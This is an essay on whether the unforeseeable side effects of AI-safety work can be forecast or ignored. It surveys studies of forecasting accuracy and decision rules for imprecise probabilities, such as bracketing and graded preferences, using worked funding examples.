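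People were arguing about RLHF's side effects before ChatGPT existed. Habryka says that over the previous two years he had often argued that RLHF would remove obstacles to selling AI products. He recalls, though he says he may be misremembering, that Christiano thought an effect as large as ChatGPT's was unlikely because companies would otherwise already have been working on RLHF. If his account is right, people knew about this risk and disagreed about its size, which fits West's view that altruists have mostly misjudged known risks. DiGiovanni writes in *Quotes* that people already knew of nearly all the ways of backfiring he collects there, but he objects that nobody can weigh them precisely enough against the benefits.

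West's view is more encouraging for people such as Richard Ngo, who think the movement can learn from its errors, because a known risk is easier to study than one nobody has imagined. But neither view supports the argument from symmetry, since in both accounts people had definite reasons on each side. If West is right, they could name the main side effects years in advance and had some evidence of their likely size, so they had to estimate those effects.

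## Can such effects be forecast?

People forecast some things well, such as tomorrow's weather or an election a week away. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill extends to the side effects of AI-safety work, because preventing an AI catastrophe is "out of distribution", a machine-learning term for a case unlike the past cases from which a program or a person learned to judge.

### Judging an unfamiliar case

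Someone can judge a case well either from practice on similar cases or from knowing how it works. Suppose a woman has driven for twenty years in a city where it never snows, and her sense of when to brake is excellent. On her first icy road she brakes where she always has and slides through the junction. Her judgement is biased towards braking too late, because a car takes longer to stop on ice and her past driving gave her no chance to learn this. A passenger who understood friction could have warned her without ever having driven on ice.

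Preventing an AI catastrophe is unfamiliar in at least three ways. The most obvious is that nobody has ever succeeded or failed at it. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar past cases, but people disagree about which cases are similar to this one. Michael Dickens, who replied to DiGiovanni's argument, notes that pessimists about AI point to what has happened to less intelligent beings when more intelligent ones arrived, while optimists point to the long record of technology improving people's lives.

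People also get no feedback on the outcome that matters. A weather forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts can check how often it rained on such days. A funder of AI-safety work can see whether a project produced a paper or a law, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely, because history happens only once. If a project lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent (invented figures), a researcher would have to observe about 150,000 worlds with the project and as many without it to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

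Finally, the causes are unlike those that people have learned to predict. Election forecasters rely on how voters and parties behaved in the past. Nobody has seen a civilisation that contains superintelligent AI, but as DiGiovanni (2025) points out in *Should you go with your best guess?*, altruists with long-term aims have to predict how their actions would affect one.

These difficulties affect some parts of a forecast more than others. The next table breaks down one possible side effect of a campaign to publicise the danger.

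| Question | Similar past cases | When we would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Will newspapers report the campaign? | Very many | Within days |
| Will a legislature pass a strict law in response? | Many, on other subjects | Within a few years |
| Will the law drive AI developers abroad? | Some, in other industries | Within several years |
| Will their move make an AI takeover more likely? | None | Perhaps never |
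| Will it make the distant future better or worse? | None | Not in our lifetimes |

A forecaster with a good record could help with the first three rows, but for someone who counts everyone's welfare, the value of the side effect depends on the last two.

### Would a better theory help?

In a 2026 exchange with DiGiovanni, Ngo argued that people can act sensibly without a model of the whole future. Evolution made people feel disgust at certain foods, and someone living a thousand years ago could reasonably trust that disgust without knowing why she had it. People also have cooperative instincts, such as honesty, and Ngo thinks following them will probably help humanity avoid conflict with itself.

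DiGiovanni replied that we have good reason to think disgust developed through feedback on the right thing, since it helps people survive in ordinary environments. Cooperative instincts may have developed because they helped small groups work together, which is very different from improving the far future for everyone.

Ngo thought this overstated the difference. He said people have often had to make unprecedented choices, such as leaving for America in the eighteenth century or planning a life during the Cold War. He accepted that many of the AI-safety movement's actions had backfired, but said that many others had succeeded, and he compared the movement to an adolescent organism. He thought that what the movement learns from these experiences may well matter more than anything it has done so far. He asked whether we would still be clueless about founding such movements if we had a theory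 of society and politics about as good as twentieth-century economics.

DiGiovanni said we would. He called founding an AI-safety movement that succeeds in improving the far future "a pretty out-of-distribution kind of sociopolitical intervention". He also asked why we should expect the lessons to outweigh the damage already done, or the damage from decisions people will soon make before they understand enough.

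Ngo's question is a good one, because a theory could help the movement as the passenger's knowledge of friction could have helped the driver. But a theory only as good as economics might tell us the direction of many individual side effects without telling us whether they do more good or harm together. Economists can often predict the direction of a single policy's effect, for example that a low cap on rents tends to cause a shortage of rental homes. They are much worse at predicting recessions, which depend on many forces acting at once.

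West took up the question in July 2026, in the session *AMA*. He asked DiGiovanni to suppose that we had an equally good theory of a closer reference class, "movements trying to shape transformative technologies". Campaigns over nuclear weapons or genetic engineering might belong to it. He also asked which of three things DiGiovanni thought was responsible for our ignorance:

- Nobody has developed the right theory yet, so research could make us less ignorant.
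- Nobody could test such a theory, because we never observe the value of the far future and success with near-term forecasts doesn't carry over.
- Even a well-tested theory would fail, because the most important considerations are of kinds that no theory can reach.

DiGiovanni answered that it was mostly the first, though he was open to versions of the other two. This is a significant concession, since it means our ignorance isn't permanent in principle. He thinks we could stop being clueless without observing the far future, but only with an extremely good theory. He sees no reason to expect a theory tested on near-term results to be precise enough about the far future, even if AI made forecasts a few years ahead much more accurate. A theory defended by argument alone would have to cover a hugely complicated web of causes and still be simple enough to use. He adds that something like the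 Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, wouldn't count, because nobody could do the calculations.

He suspected that we would still be clueless with West's theory, but was unsure because he couldn't picture the theory in any detail. He and Ngo therefore disagree mainly about how much people can learn, and how soon. West's closer reference class would help most with near-term questions, such as whether a movement gets the treaty it wants. It would help less with the far future, because a reference class is useful only if we know how its members turned out, and we don't know the full consequences of past movements.

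### Forecasts that look decades ahead

Debates about long-range forecasting tend to rely on anecdotes. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that optimists cite a few old forecasts that look prescient, while pessimists cite a few that failed badly. The ideal test would be a series of well-designed experiments with many forecasts, but each would take at least ten years to produce a result.

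*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes some of the few studies of forecasting accuracy. Fye and co-workers (2013) found that 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, compared with 14 percent of those 11 years or more ahead. A 14 percent success rate isn't necessarily worse than chance, because a forecast that a particular technology will arrive by a particular date can fail in many ways. In 2011, assessors judged 13 predictions from another set of 18 to be correct, or 72 percent. The success rate depends a great deal on what people are trying to predict.

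*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides a more informative test. It scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated how likely each of several countries was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. They also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

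Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the researchers say they were surprised by how well the specialists distinguished countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that wouldn't, even 25 years ahead. This is good evidence that people can know something useful about the world decades from now.

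But Tetlock and colleagues list serious weaknesses in their study, including small samples, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think. They also rescored the forecasts as if some events had gone differently. The specialists' advantage grew in the scenario where Iran acquired the bomb before 2022 and disappeared in the one with a nuclear war. Specialists in 1988 could also draw on more than forty years of experience with nuclear weapons.

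The study raises another difficulty, which is that small risks add up in a way that many people misjudge. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4 percent.

Some people add up the yearly figures and get 100 percent, while others average them and get 1 percent. The same arithmetic applies to side effects. If a campaign raises the yearly chance of a major AI accident from 1 percent to 1.1 percent, the chance of at least one accident over 25 years rises from about 22 to 24 percent. A forecaster looking one year ahead could easily miss an increase of a tenth of a percentage point.

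Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, for which futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their ranges added up to 2.75 expected attacks and the top to 5.4. Apparently there was one. The experts may have exaggerated the danger, but if the attacks were independent, the chance of one or none was about 24 percent if 2.75 was the right figure and about 3 percent if 5.4 was. The ten-year record is therefore decent evidence against the experts' highest estimates but not against their middle ones.

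### Forecasting what an action will do

Forecasting a side effect means predicting what an action will change, which forecasters rarely have to do. For example, predicting whether a treaty will change which countries have nuclear weapons is different from predicting which countries will have them. According to a progress report on the funding platform Manifund, almost all earlier forecasting research was about the state of the world, not the effects of actions.

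Randomised trials let researchers score forecasts of a programme's effects, because the people who don't receive the programme show roughly what would have happened without it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a 2023 survey that rewarded people for predicting the effects of economic development programmes after two to nine years. The survey compared academics who studied the subject with superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. The Manifund report says that forecasters outperformed academics, but that the sample was limited. In a larger exercise, 511 people made 25,980 forecasts about seven trials, each with at least five years of data. Experienced forecasters and academics both did better than lay people.

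The broadest evidence comes from *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), which examined forecasts for 100 research projects. The average forecast predicted the size of an effect quite well, so the effects of actions are at least somewhat predictable. But forecasters overestimated effects on average, expertise in a field didn't make them more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

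If funders of AI-safety work also overestimate direct effects, it takes less harm from side effects than they think to cancel out a project's benefit. The hypothetical publicity campaign, for example, broke even when its side effect was 55 percent likely to be bad. If its true direct effect is +6 instead of +10, it breaks even at 53 percent.

These studies also measure effects that researchers chose in advance. A trial of a school programme may measure attendance and test scores, but it is unlikely to detect a change in local politics unless someone thought to look for one. Forecasters' success in such trials is therefore better evidence that they can predict intended effects than that they can predict unintended ones.

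Researchers sometimes use an early result, called a surrogate outcome, to estimate one that arrives too late to measure. For example, they might use children's test scores to estimate what the children will earn as adults. The economist David Rhys Bernard tested this approach. It works only if someone knows how the surrogate and the later outcome are related, usually from cases where people observed both. Economists can sometimes get such data by waiting. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the long-run effects of a development programme in Sierra Leone and compared them with forecasts. Possible surrogates for AI safety include the number of safety researchers and the strictness of companies' tests, but nobody has observed how either is related to the chance of an AI takeover.

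### AI forecasters and forecasts about AI

Better forecasting tools could help with the questions at the top of the earlier table, because people can check the answers and improve their methods. DiGiovanni also allows that sufficiently advanced AI could perhaps overcome cluelessness. But a good record on questions such as whether a legislature will pass a law wouldn't be evidence of skill at the questions at the bottom of the table. We would need another reason to trust an AI's answers to those.

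The date when powerful AI arrives can determine whether a side effect does more good or more harm. Suppose the invented campaign is equally likely to attract researchers or start a race. The race would begin at once, but the researchers would need ten years to do their most useful work. If powerful AI arrives around 2050, the researchers may be worth the full +100, so the side effect has an expected value of zero and the campaign is worth +10. If it arrives in 2028, the researchers may be worth only +10, so the side effect is worth −45 and the campaign −35. Someone who sets the side effect to zero is therefore relying on a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, even if she hasn't stated one.

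People's forecasts about AI differ, and more discussion may not bring them closer. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and superforecasters to estimate several threats to humanity and rewarded them for sharing their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. DiGiovanni takes such persistent disagreement as evidence that intuitions about AI risk aren't precise enough. One group may still be well calibrated, but outsiders can't tell which one from the discussion.

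### Does beating chance in politics carry over?

Gregory Lewis accepts that the far future is harder to predict than next year's politics, but he thinks the difference is one of degree. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked whether any member of the European Union besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. The answer depended on the politics of 27 countries, which Lewis knew little about. He guessed that the chance was 10 percent, and no country scheduled one.

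Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the forecast and the result, so lower scores are better. Lewis uses the version that adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no". A forecast of 10 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and always guessing 50 percent scores 0.5. Lewis averaged about 0.23 on subjects he says he knew very little about, and the median forecaster on the same questions averaged about 0.32. Both did better than always guessing 50 percent. One commenter thought 0.32 was worse, but that confuses this version of the score with one that counts a single outcome, on which always guessing 50 percent scores 0.25.

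Lewis argues that forecasters, like altruists, have to reason through long chains of uncertain steps, weigh considerations that affect each other, and accept that they may have missed something important. Forecasters' exact guesses still beat chance, so he thinks similar reasoning should help us at least somewhat in judging which actions are better.

However, beating chance may require less insight than this suggests. If one event in five on a forecasting site happens, somebody who knew only that could answer 20 percent every time and average 0.32, the same as Lewis's median forecaster. Lewis says his own 10 percent came mostly from a base rate, but he replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond base rates. In early 2019, for example, they had to judge whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as President Trump's chief of staff. White House staff turnover gave them a starting point,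 but a rumour that his job was at risk might have justified raising a 10 percent chance of his departure to 11 percent or to 67 percent. This is a fair reply, and Lewis says forecasters' revisions tend to make them more accurate. But forecasters have seen enough political rumours to learn how often they come true, and nobody has had that kind of practice with the side effects of preventing an AI takeover.

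Dickens makes an argument similar to Lewis's. He places forecasts on a spectrum from dice rolls through geopolitics to the far future, and sees no reason to draw a line beyond which forecasting becomes impossible. He argues that 2027, like the far future, will be unprecedented in many ways. He therefore asks why anyone who doubts that superforecasters' skill carries over to the far future should trust them about 2027 just because they did well up to 2025.

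One difference is that we have often seen forecasting skill carry over from one year to the next, but never from geopolitics to the value of the far future. Dickens is right that there may be no sharp line, but skill could still fade gradually to nothing along his spectrum. He also points out that mathematicians can often tell whether a conjecture is true long before they can prove it. This is a good example of useful intuition that nobody can fully explain, but mathematicians can train theirs because they have seen many conjectures proved or refuted.

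DiGiovanni replies to Lewis that an imprecise credence isn't the same as a random guess, so showing that exact forecasts beat random ones doesn't show that imprecise credences are a mistake. He adds that to apply the record of geopolitical forecasting to the far future, we would need to judge how well the skill carries over, and he thinks that judgement should itself be very imprecise. He also argues that intuition can be worse than chance, citing work by Tetlock in which undergraduates forecast less accurately than "dart-throwing chimps", and research on systematic overconfidence about the stock market.

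A simple model helps to show why this last point matters. Suppose a campaign affects the future through a chain of causes, and we have to judge the direction of each link, such as whether a law makes developers more careful or less. If we judge each link correctly with probability *r*, and our mistakes are independent, the probability that we get the overall direction of a chain with *n* links right is

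½ + ½ × (2*r* − 1)ⁿ.

| Chain | Chance of getting the overall direction right |
|---|---|
| One link, judged correctly 70% of the time | 70% |
| Two such links | 58% |
| Three such links | 53.2% |
| Five such links | 50.5% |
| Three such links and one judged correctly 45% of the time | 49.7% |

Lewis is right that the overall guess is better than chance as long as we are better than chance at every link. But if we are even slightly worse than chance at a single link, the overall guess is worse than chance, however good we are at the others. The driver on ice was worse than chance because her usual judgement reliably misled her. If we knew that our judgement about a link was misleading us, we could reverse our answer, but in unfamiliar conditions we may not know.

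Even a small advantage over chance would be useful if we were sure of it. If we are right 50.5 percent of the time about the direction of a side effect worth plus or minus 100, acting on our guess gains 1 on average. If we know only that we are right between 45 and 60 percent of the time, the average gain could be anywhere from −10 to +20.

Researchers could make some progress on this question through experiments. DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered considerations that overturned earlier views. If a method stayed accurate even in the fields where such discoveries were more common, that would be some reason to trust it in a field where we expect many more of them. This would still be extrapolation, but with better support than extrapolating directly from elections to the far future.

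### What unfamiliarity supports

Unfamiliarity is as good a reason to doubt a confident estimate that AI-safety work does more harm than good as it is to doubt one that the work does far more good than harm. Some people count the side effects as zero because nobody can forecast them, but this is also an estimate. We have no more experience from which to learn that the odds are even than to learn that they are 45 or 60 percent, so our inexperience is no reason to expect the side effects to cancel out.

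Dickens defends cancellation with an example in which he is asked which of two unseen piles of objects is heavier, and has weak reasons to favour each. He thinks it reasonable to regard the piles as balanced in expectation, though he would be surprised if they weighed exactly the same. This seems right, because almost everything he knows about one pile is also true of the other. But the good and bad side effects of a campaign aren't interchangeable in this way, because we know specific and different things about each.

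He then supposes that the person shows him a pebble from the left pile. He is inclined to think that the left pile is probably heavier, because a pebble picked at random is more likely to come from the larger pile. By his reasoning, the piles stop being balanced in expectation as soon as he learns anything about what is in them. People already know of many side effects of AI-safety work, so their position is more like his after he has seen the pebble, and they also may not know how the pebble was chosen.

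There is also a statistical argument for zero. When evidence about a particular case is weak, statisticians often move their estimate towards the average for similar cases. If *w* is the weight they give to the evidence about the case itself, then

revised estimate = *w* × own estimate + (1 − *w*) × average for the reference class.

The weight *w* should be small in unfamiliar conditions, so the revised estimate will be close to the class average. For example, a funder might estimate a campaign's side effects at +30 but give this estimate a weight of 0.1.

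| Average side effect in the reference class | Revised estimate |
|---|---|
| +5 | +7.5 |
| 0 | +3 |
| −5 | −1.5 |

The result depends mostly on the class average, which nobody has measured. Christiano's view that good developments tend to help each other suggests a positive average, while Friederich's view that long-term efforts are prone to backfiring suggests a negative one. Even an average of zero gives a revised estimate of +3, unless the funder ignores what she knows about the campaign.

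## How to choose if side effects are not set to zero

A funder who can't forecast a project's side effects, and has no good reason to count them as zero, still has to decide what to do with her money. Philosophers and forum writers have proposed several rules for this situation. The rules are easiest to compare when applied to the same choice.

The funder can pay for a campaign to publicise the danger from AI, pay for a hotline on which rival governments could negotiate about AI, or do nothing. The side effects depend on whether governments turn out to be cautious or competitive. The campaign leads cautious governments to pass good laws but competitive ones to race. The hotline helps competitive governments avoid a clash but encourages cautious ones to prepare for a race. In these invented figures, the direct effects fall on people alive today and the side effects on later generations.

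| | Direct effect | Side effect if governments are cautious | Side effect if they are competitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +4 | +6 | −6 | +10 or −2 |
| Hotline | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 or +1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The funder has so little evidence that she can't rule out any probability that governments are competitive. The campaign's expected value could therefore be anywhere from −2 to +10, and the hotline's anywhere from −1 to +1. Under the maximality rule, she prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable probability function, so she has no preference between any two of the three options.

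### Leaving out what one cannot judge

Bracketing means choosing by the effects one can assess and leaving out the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common intuition into an exact rule. Jesse Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains the reasoning with bednets. A donor has a reason to buy nets because they would protect children. When she tries to count the effects on everybody else too, she no longer knows which option is best overall, but that ignorance doesn't cancel her reason to protect the children.

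The version that Kollin and colleagues prefer is called top-down bracketing. To compare two options, one follows these steps:

1. List everyone the choice might affect.
2. Find the groups for which the comparison is clear, meaning that every reasonable probability function gives the same verdict on the group's total welfare.
3. Enlarge each group until adding anyone else would make the comparison unclear.
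4. Prefer an option if it is at least as good for all of these largest groups and better for at least one.

For people alive today, the campaign is clearly better than the hotline (+4 against +0.5). Adding later generations makes the comparison unclear, so people alive today are the largest group for which it is clear. The funder should therefore choose the campaign. By the same reasoning, the hotline is better than doing nothing.

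This looks like the result of setting the side effects to zero, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose a fourth project would certainly give later generations +5 and today's people nothing. If the side effects were set to zero, the campaign would be worth +4 and the fourth project would beat it. Under bracketing, the campaign wins. Later generations would get between −6 and +6 from the campaign and +5 from the fourth project, so it is unclear which is better for them, and the funder leaves them out of the comparison. She therefore ignores a guaranteed benefit of +5, which should trouble someone who cares about everyone.

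DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, had earlier doubted that a bracketed reason is as strong as it would be if everything else cancelled. He still cares about the effects he can't weigh, so he wasn't sure the verdict had much moral urgency. In *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, the pseudonymous forum user Impartial Partially (2026) replies that this doubt would also undermine ordinary decisions under risk. If an act saves a life and has exactly even odds of an enormous later benefit or an equally large harm, we think the life is a good reason to act, even though the later effects won't be zero. This is a fair reply, but with exactly even odds we know that the expected value of the later effects is zero, and with bracketing we don't. The +5 project shows that this difference can change the choice.

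Giving less weight to effects in the distant future would also favour the campaign. Kollin and colleagues reject this because it conflicts with impartiality and the effects hardest to judge aren't always the most distant.

### Different ways of grouping the effects

DiGiovanni also objected that one can group effects in many ways. To justify donating, a donor can say that she is confident bednets save lives and has no idea about everything else. But she could equally justify not donating by saying that she is confident her donation makes some possible world full of happy people less likely, and has no idea about everything else. Similarly, an opponent of the campaign could focus on the futures in which it starts a race and leave out the others.

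Kollin and colleagues restrict the grouping by asking where the welfare occurs. They consider two main answers, persons and regions of space and time. Persons seem to be what matters morally, but as Greaves's example of the old lady shows, small acts change who is born. Some happy people would exist only if the campaign went ahead, and others only if it didn't. If we count not existing as zero welfare, the campaign is clearly better for the first group and clearly worse for the second, so top-down bracketing gives no verdict.

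Grouping by region avoids this problem. Toronto in 2226 will probably contain people whatever the funder does, and she has no idea which choice would be better for them, so she can leave that region out. But it is hard to see why an impartial person should care about regions themselves. The funder must therefore choose between a grouping that is well justified morally but often gives no answer and one that gives answers but has little moral justification.

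### Judging person by person

In bottom-up bracketing, one asks which option is better for each individual, leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the welfare of the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject this version because of cases like the following one, which uses their figures.

| | If governments are cautious | If they are competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | Ana +1, Tom +10, Mei 0 | Ana +1, Tom 0, Mei +10 |
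| Project B | Ana 0, Tom 0, Mei +20 | Ana 0, Tom +20, Mei 0 |

Project B produces 20 units of welfare whatever governments are like, and Project A produces 11. But it is unclear which project is better for Tom or for Mei, because that depends on the unknown probability. Bottom-up bracketing leaves both out and chooses A because it is better for Ana.

*Impartial Partially* accepts this result. Ana can complain if the funder chooses B, while neither Tom nor Mei has a settled complaint against A. The essay argues that if our reasons to help come from individuals, we should find out what each of them has reason to want before adding anything up. It supports this with an example of an infinite line of people, with one person at every whole number of welfare, positive and negative. Making each of them 100 units better off is plainly an improvement, even though the overall pattern is still one person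 at every level. This is good evidence that looking only at totals and patterns can hide something important. However, everyone in that example is clearly better off, whereas in the case of Ana, Tom and Mei the rule ignores two people because their prospects are uncertain.

The essay shared second place in the forum's August competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, and Aldred and Tremlett published the judges' comments. Mogensen praised its rigour but doubted that the rule supports A even in this case, because it depends on how we pick out individuals. If we invent a name for "whoever would get +20 from Project B", the person with that name is certain to be worse off under A and so has a complaint too. DiGiovanni said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version, though he thinks moments in people's lives are more plausible units than whole people. But he was pessimistic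 that any well-justified form of bracketing would tell us what to do. A donation to a malaria charity seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we don't know how to balance the two groups.

### Going round in a circle

Both versions of bracketing can rank three options in a circle. The figures here are again from Kollin and colleagues.

| | People alive today | Later generations, if governments are cautious | Later generations, if they are competitive |
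|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Project Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

It is unclear whether X or Y is better for later generations, so the choice depends on the effects on today's people, and X wins. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z is better than X for later generations by at least 8, whatever governments are like, and this outweighs the loss of 2 to today's people. So X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. A funder who started with X might pay a small fee to swap it for Z, another to swap Z for Y, and another to swap Y for X, leaving her with the project she started with and less money.

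Kollin and colleagues answer that she should judge whole plans rather than single swaps. Under their rule, she first rules out any plan that is clearly worse in total than another she could carry out, then uses bracketing to choose among the rest. Keeping X is clearly better than paying three fees to get it back, so she would never choose to pay them. But they suspect that the rule sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when it obviously should, which is a serious weakness for anyone who hopes to learn more about side effects.

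### Why bracketing may favour near-term aims

So far, bracketing has favored the campaign because we assumed that its direct effect was a secure benefit to people alive today. That assumption is generous, since they would also suffer if a race led to catastrophe within a few years. Suppose that 5 of the 6 units of the campaign's side effect fall on them. Their total would then range from −1 to +9, so it is no longer clear that the campaign is good for them. It isn't clear for later generations either, so bracketing gives no reason to prefer the campaign to doing nothing.

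A grant for bednets affects the children who sleep under the nets much more than one campaign could, and it is clearly good for them. If it is unclear whether the grant or the campaign is better for everybody else, bracketing favours the grant, however small its benefit is compared with what is at stake in AI.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing generally favours near-term aims over long-term ones. They accept that some lasting outcomes, such as human extinction, may be clearly bad, but they argue, citing Friederich, that we don't know whether our actions make those outcomes more or less likely.

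People who expect dangerous AI soon can reply that it might kill the children protected by bed nets, so AI-safety work could be justified by its benefit to those same children. But its supporters would have to show that a particular project lowers this danger on every reasonable probability function, and that it does more for those it clearly helps than nets or the best animal charities do. DiGiovanni denies the first claim. Bracketing therefore helps AI-safety work only if the work's near-term benefit is already established. People who use bracketing also still have to study near-term side effects, such as whether people whose lives the nets save will eat more meat from factory farms.

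DiGiovanni has applied bracketing to moral views as well. Suppose the funder gives some weight to impartial concern for all consequences and some to the view that the public has a right to know about dangers. Impartial concern does not favor either running the campaign or not running it. DiGiovanni proposes that she can set aside a moral view that favors neither option, so she can run the campaign because of the public's right to know. She would not need to make any claim about the sum of the side effects, but she would no longer be choosing the campaign as the best way to help everyone.

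### Preferring by degrees

Magnus Vinding agrees with Lewis that the maximality rule gives a single probability function too much power. The rule gives no preference for an action that might prevent a lifetime of torture if, on one reasonable function, the action would add a billionth of a second of torture. If new evidence removed that tiny harm, the preference would suddenly appear.

Vinding thinks one option can be better than another to some degree. As one possible measure, he takes the range of each option's expected value and calculates

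(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B).

The campaign's range of −2 to +10 has a midpoint of 4 and a half-width of 6. The hotline's range of −1 to +1 has a midpoint of 0 and a half-width of 1. The degree to which the campaign is better is therefore (4 − 0) ÷ (6 + 1) = 4/7, or about 0.57, on a scale from −1 (full preference for the hotline) to +1 (full preference for the campaign). If either option were better on every probability function, it would get a full preference regardless of the formula.

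Using the midpoint doesn't bring back the assumption that side effects are zero. The campaign's midpoint equals its direct effect only because its side effects reach equally far in both directions. If they ran from −10 to +6, the campaign's midpoint would be +2. So the funder needs an argument for both ends of the range.

The judges thought this was the main difficulty. Clifton, who was on the panel with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, found the idea of graded preferences novel and interesting. But according to Aldred and Tremlett, he thinks the boundaries of our probabilities are in practice "hopelessly fuzzy", so we can't say whether one option is better to any degree. The example shows how much the boundaries matter.

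| Range of the campaign's expected value | Degree to which it beats the hotline |
|---|---|
| −2 to +20 | +0.75 |
| −2 to +10 | +0.57 |
| −12 to +10 | −0.08 |

The funder can't defend choosing −2 over −12 if she has no idea how bad a race would be, and that choice reverses the result. Vinding accepts that the degrees may themselves be vague. He expects the comparison to be unclear in fewer cases than under the maximality rule, because a small change in a boundary makes only a small change in the degree. This seems right when the boundaries are slightly uncertain, but it helps less when they could be almost anywhere.

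Clifton also objects that adding the same thing to both options can reverse their ranking. Suppose four advisers represent the reasonable probability functions, and each estimates the value of two projects. The funder then learns of a background event that will happen whichever project she chooses. The advisers value this event at −1, −1, +1 and +1.

| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 | Adviser 4 | Midpoint |
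|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Project B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A and the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B and the event | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Project A is better before she counts the event and Project B is better afterwards, although the event has nothing to do with the choice. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, since the event changes the range of total outcomes she faces. But the result is strange for someone who wants to know what difference her money makes. She could avoid it by taking the midpoint of the *difference* between the projects, which gives the same 4/7 for the campaign and the hotline. Clifton suggests developing this version but notes that it can rank options in a circle.

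Mogensen raised a more basic doubt. The maximality rule is supposed to settle whether to prefer A to B, which seems to be a yes-or-no question. A funder with a single grant must still decide whether 0.57 is enough.

### Options that are never best

Elliott Thornley, who won the competition, argues that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule out many options. In his example, one action saves 100 lives if some claim is true, another saves 100 lives if it is false, and a third saves one life for certain. We have no idea whether the claim is true. Under the maximality rule, each of the first two actions is incomparable with the third, because each might save nobody. But we could toss a fair coin to choose between the first two. This saves 50 lives in expectation however likely the claim is, so it is better than saving one.

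The same reasoning rules out the funder's option of doing nothing. Suppose she tosses two coins, runs the campaign if both land heads, and otherwise pays for the hotline.

| | If governments are cautious | If they are competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +10 | −2 |
| Hotline | −1 | +1 |
| Two coins | +1.75 | +0.25 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

The coins give this plan a positive expected value in both cases, so it beats doing nothing on every probability function, even though neither project does so alone. More generally, under some technical conditions, if an option isn't the best on any reasonable probability function, some lottery over the other options beats it on all of them. Thornley concludes that one shouldn't choose such an option but may choose any option that is uniquely best on at least one function.

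If Thornley is right, DiGiovanni is wrong to conclude that impartial concern never justifies a preference. But Thornley's rule still lets the funder choose either project. The campaign is better if the probability that governments are competitive is below about 79 percent, and the hotline is better above that. She may pick 50 percent, which makes the campaign's side effects cancel, but she may also pick 90 percent and fund the hotline. So the rule allows her to act as if the side effects were zero, but gives her no reason to believe they are.

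It is also hard to tell which real options are never best. Thornley suggested that giving $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation is one, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that all three amounts might be tied for best if a cent makes no difference, and Thornley conceded this.

Clifton called the argument "really neat" but said it had not yet moved him much on cluelessness. In comments reproduced by Aldred and Tremlett, he says that being best on one probability function is very thin support for an option. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another, on which one should leave and campaign for a pause. He is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views. He also doubts that anyone has to prefer the lottery. Once the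 coins have landed on heads, the funder faces the campaign alone, and its value again ranges from −2 to +10, so she has no preference for carrying out the plan she had preferred.

### Preferring simple arguments

A funder could also give priority to effects supported by simple arguments that hold under many assumptions. Toby Crisford defends this kind of preference in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, a shortlisted entry in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026).

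Like Christiano's warning about brittle arguments, this rule protects the funder from clever arguments with a mistake in one step, and she can apply it without listing every possible future. But it wouldn't remove the campaign's main side effect, because the argument that a warning about AI's power may encourage a race is about as simple as the argument that it may encourage caution. It would mostly remove more exotic effects, which could still be large in total, as in the model of branching effects. DiGiovanni's question about rules of thumb also applies, since a funder who cares about all consequences needs a reason to expect this rule to lead to better ones.

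### Waiting, learning and saving

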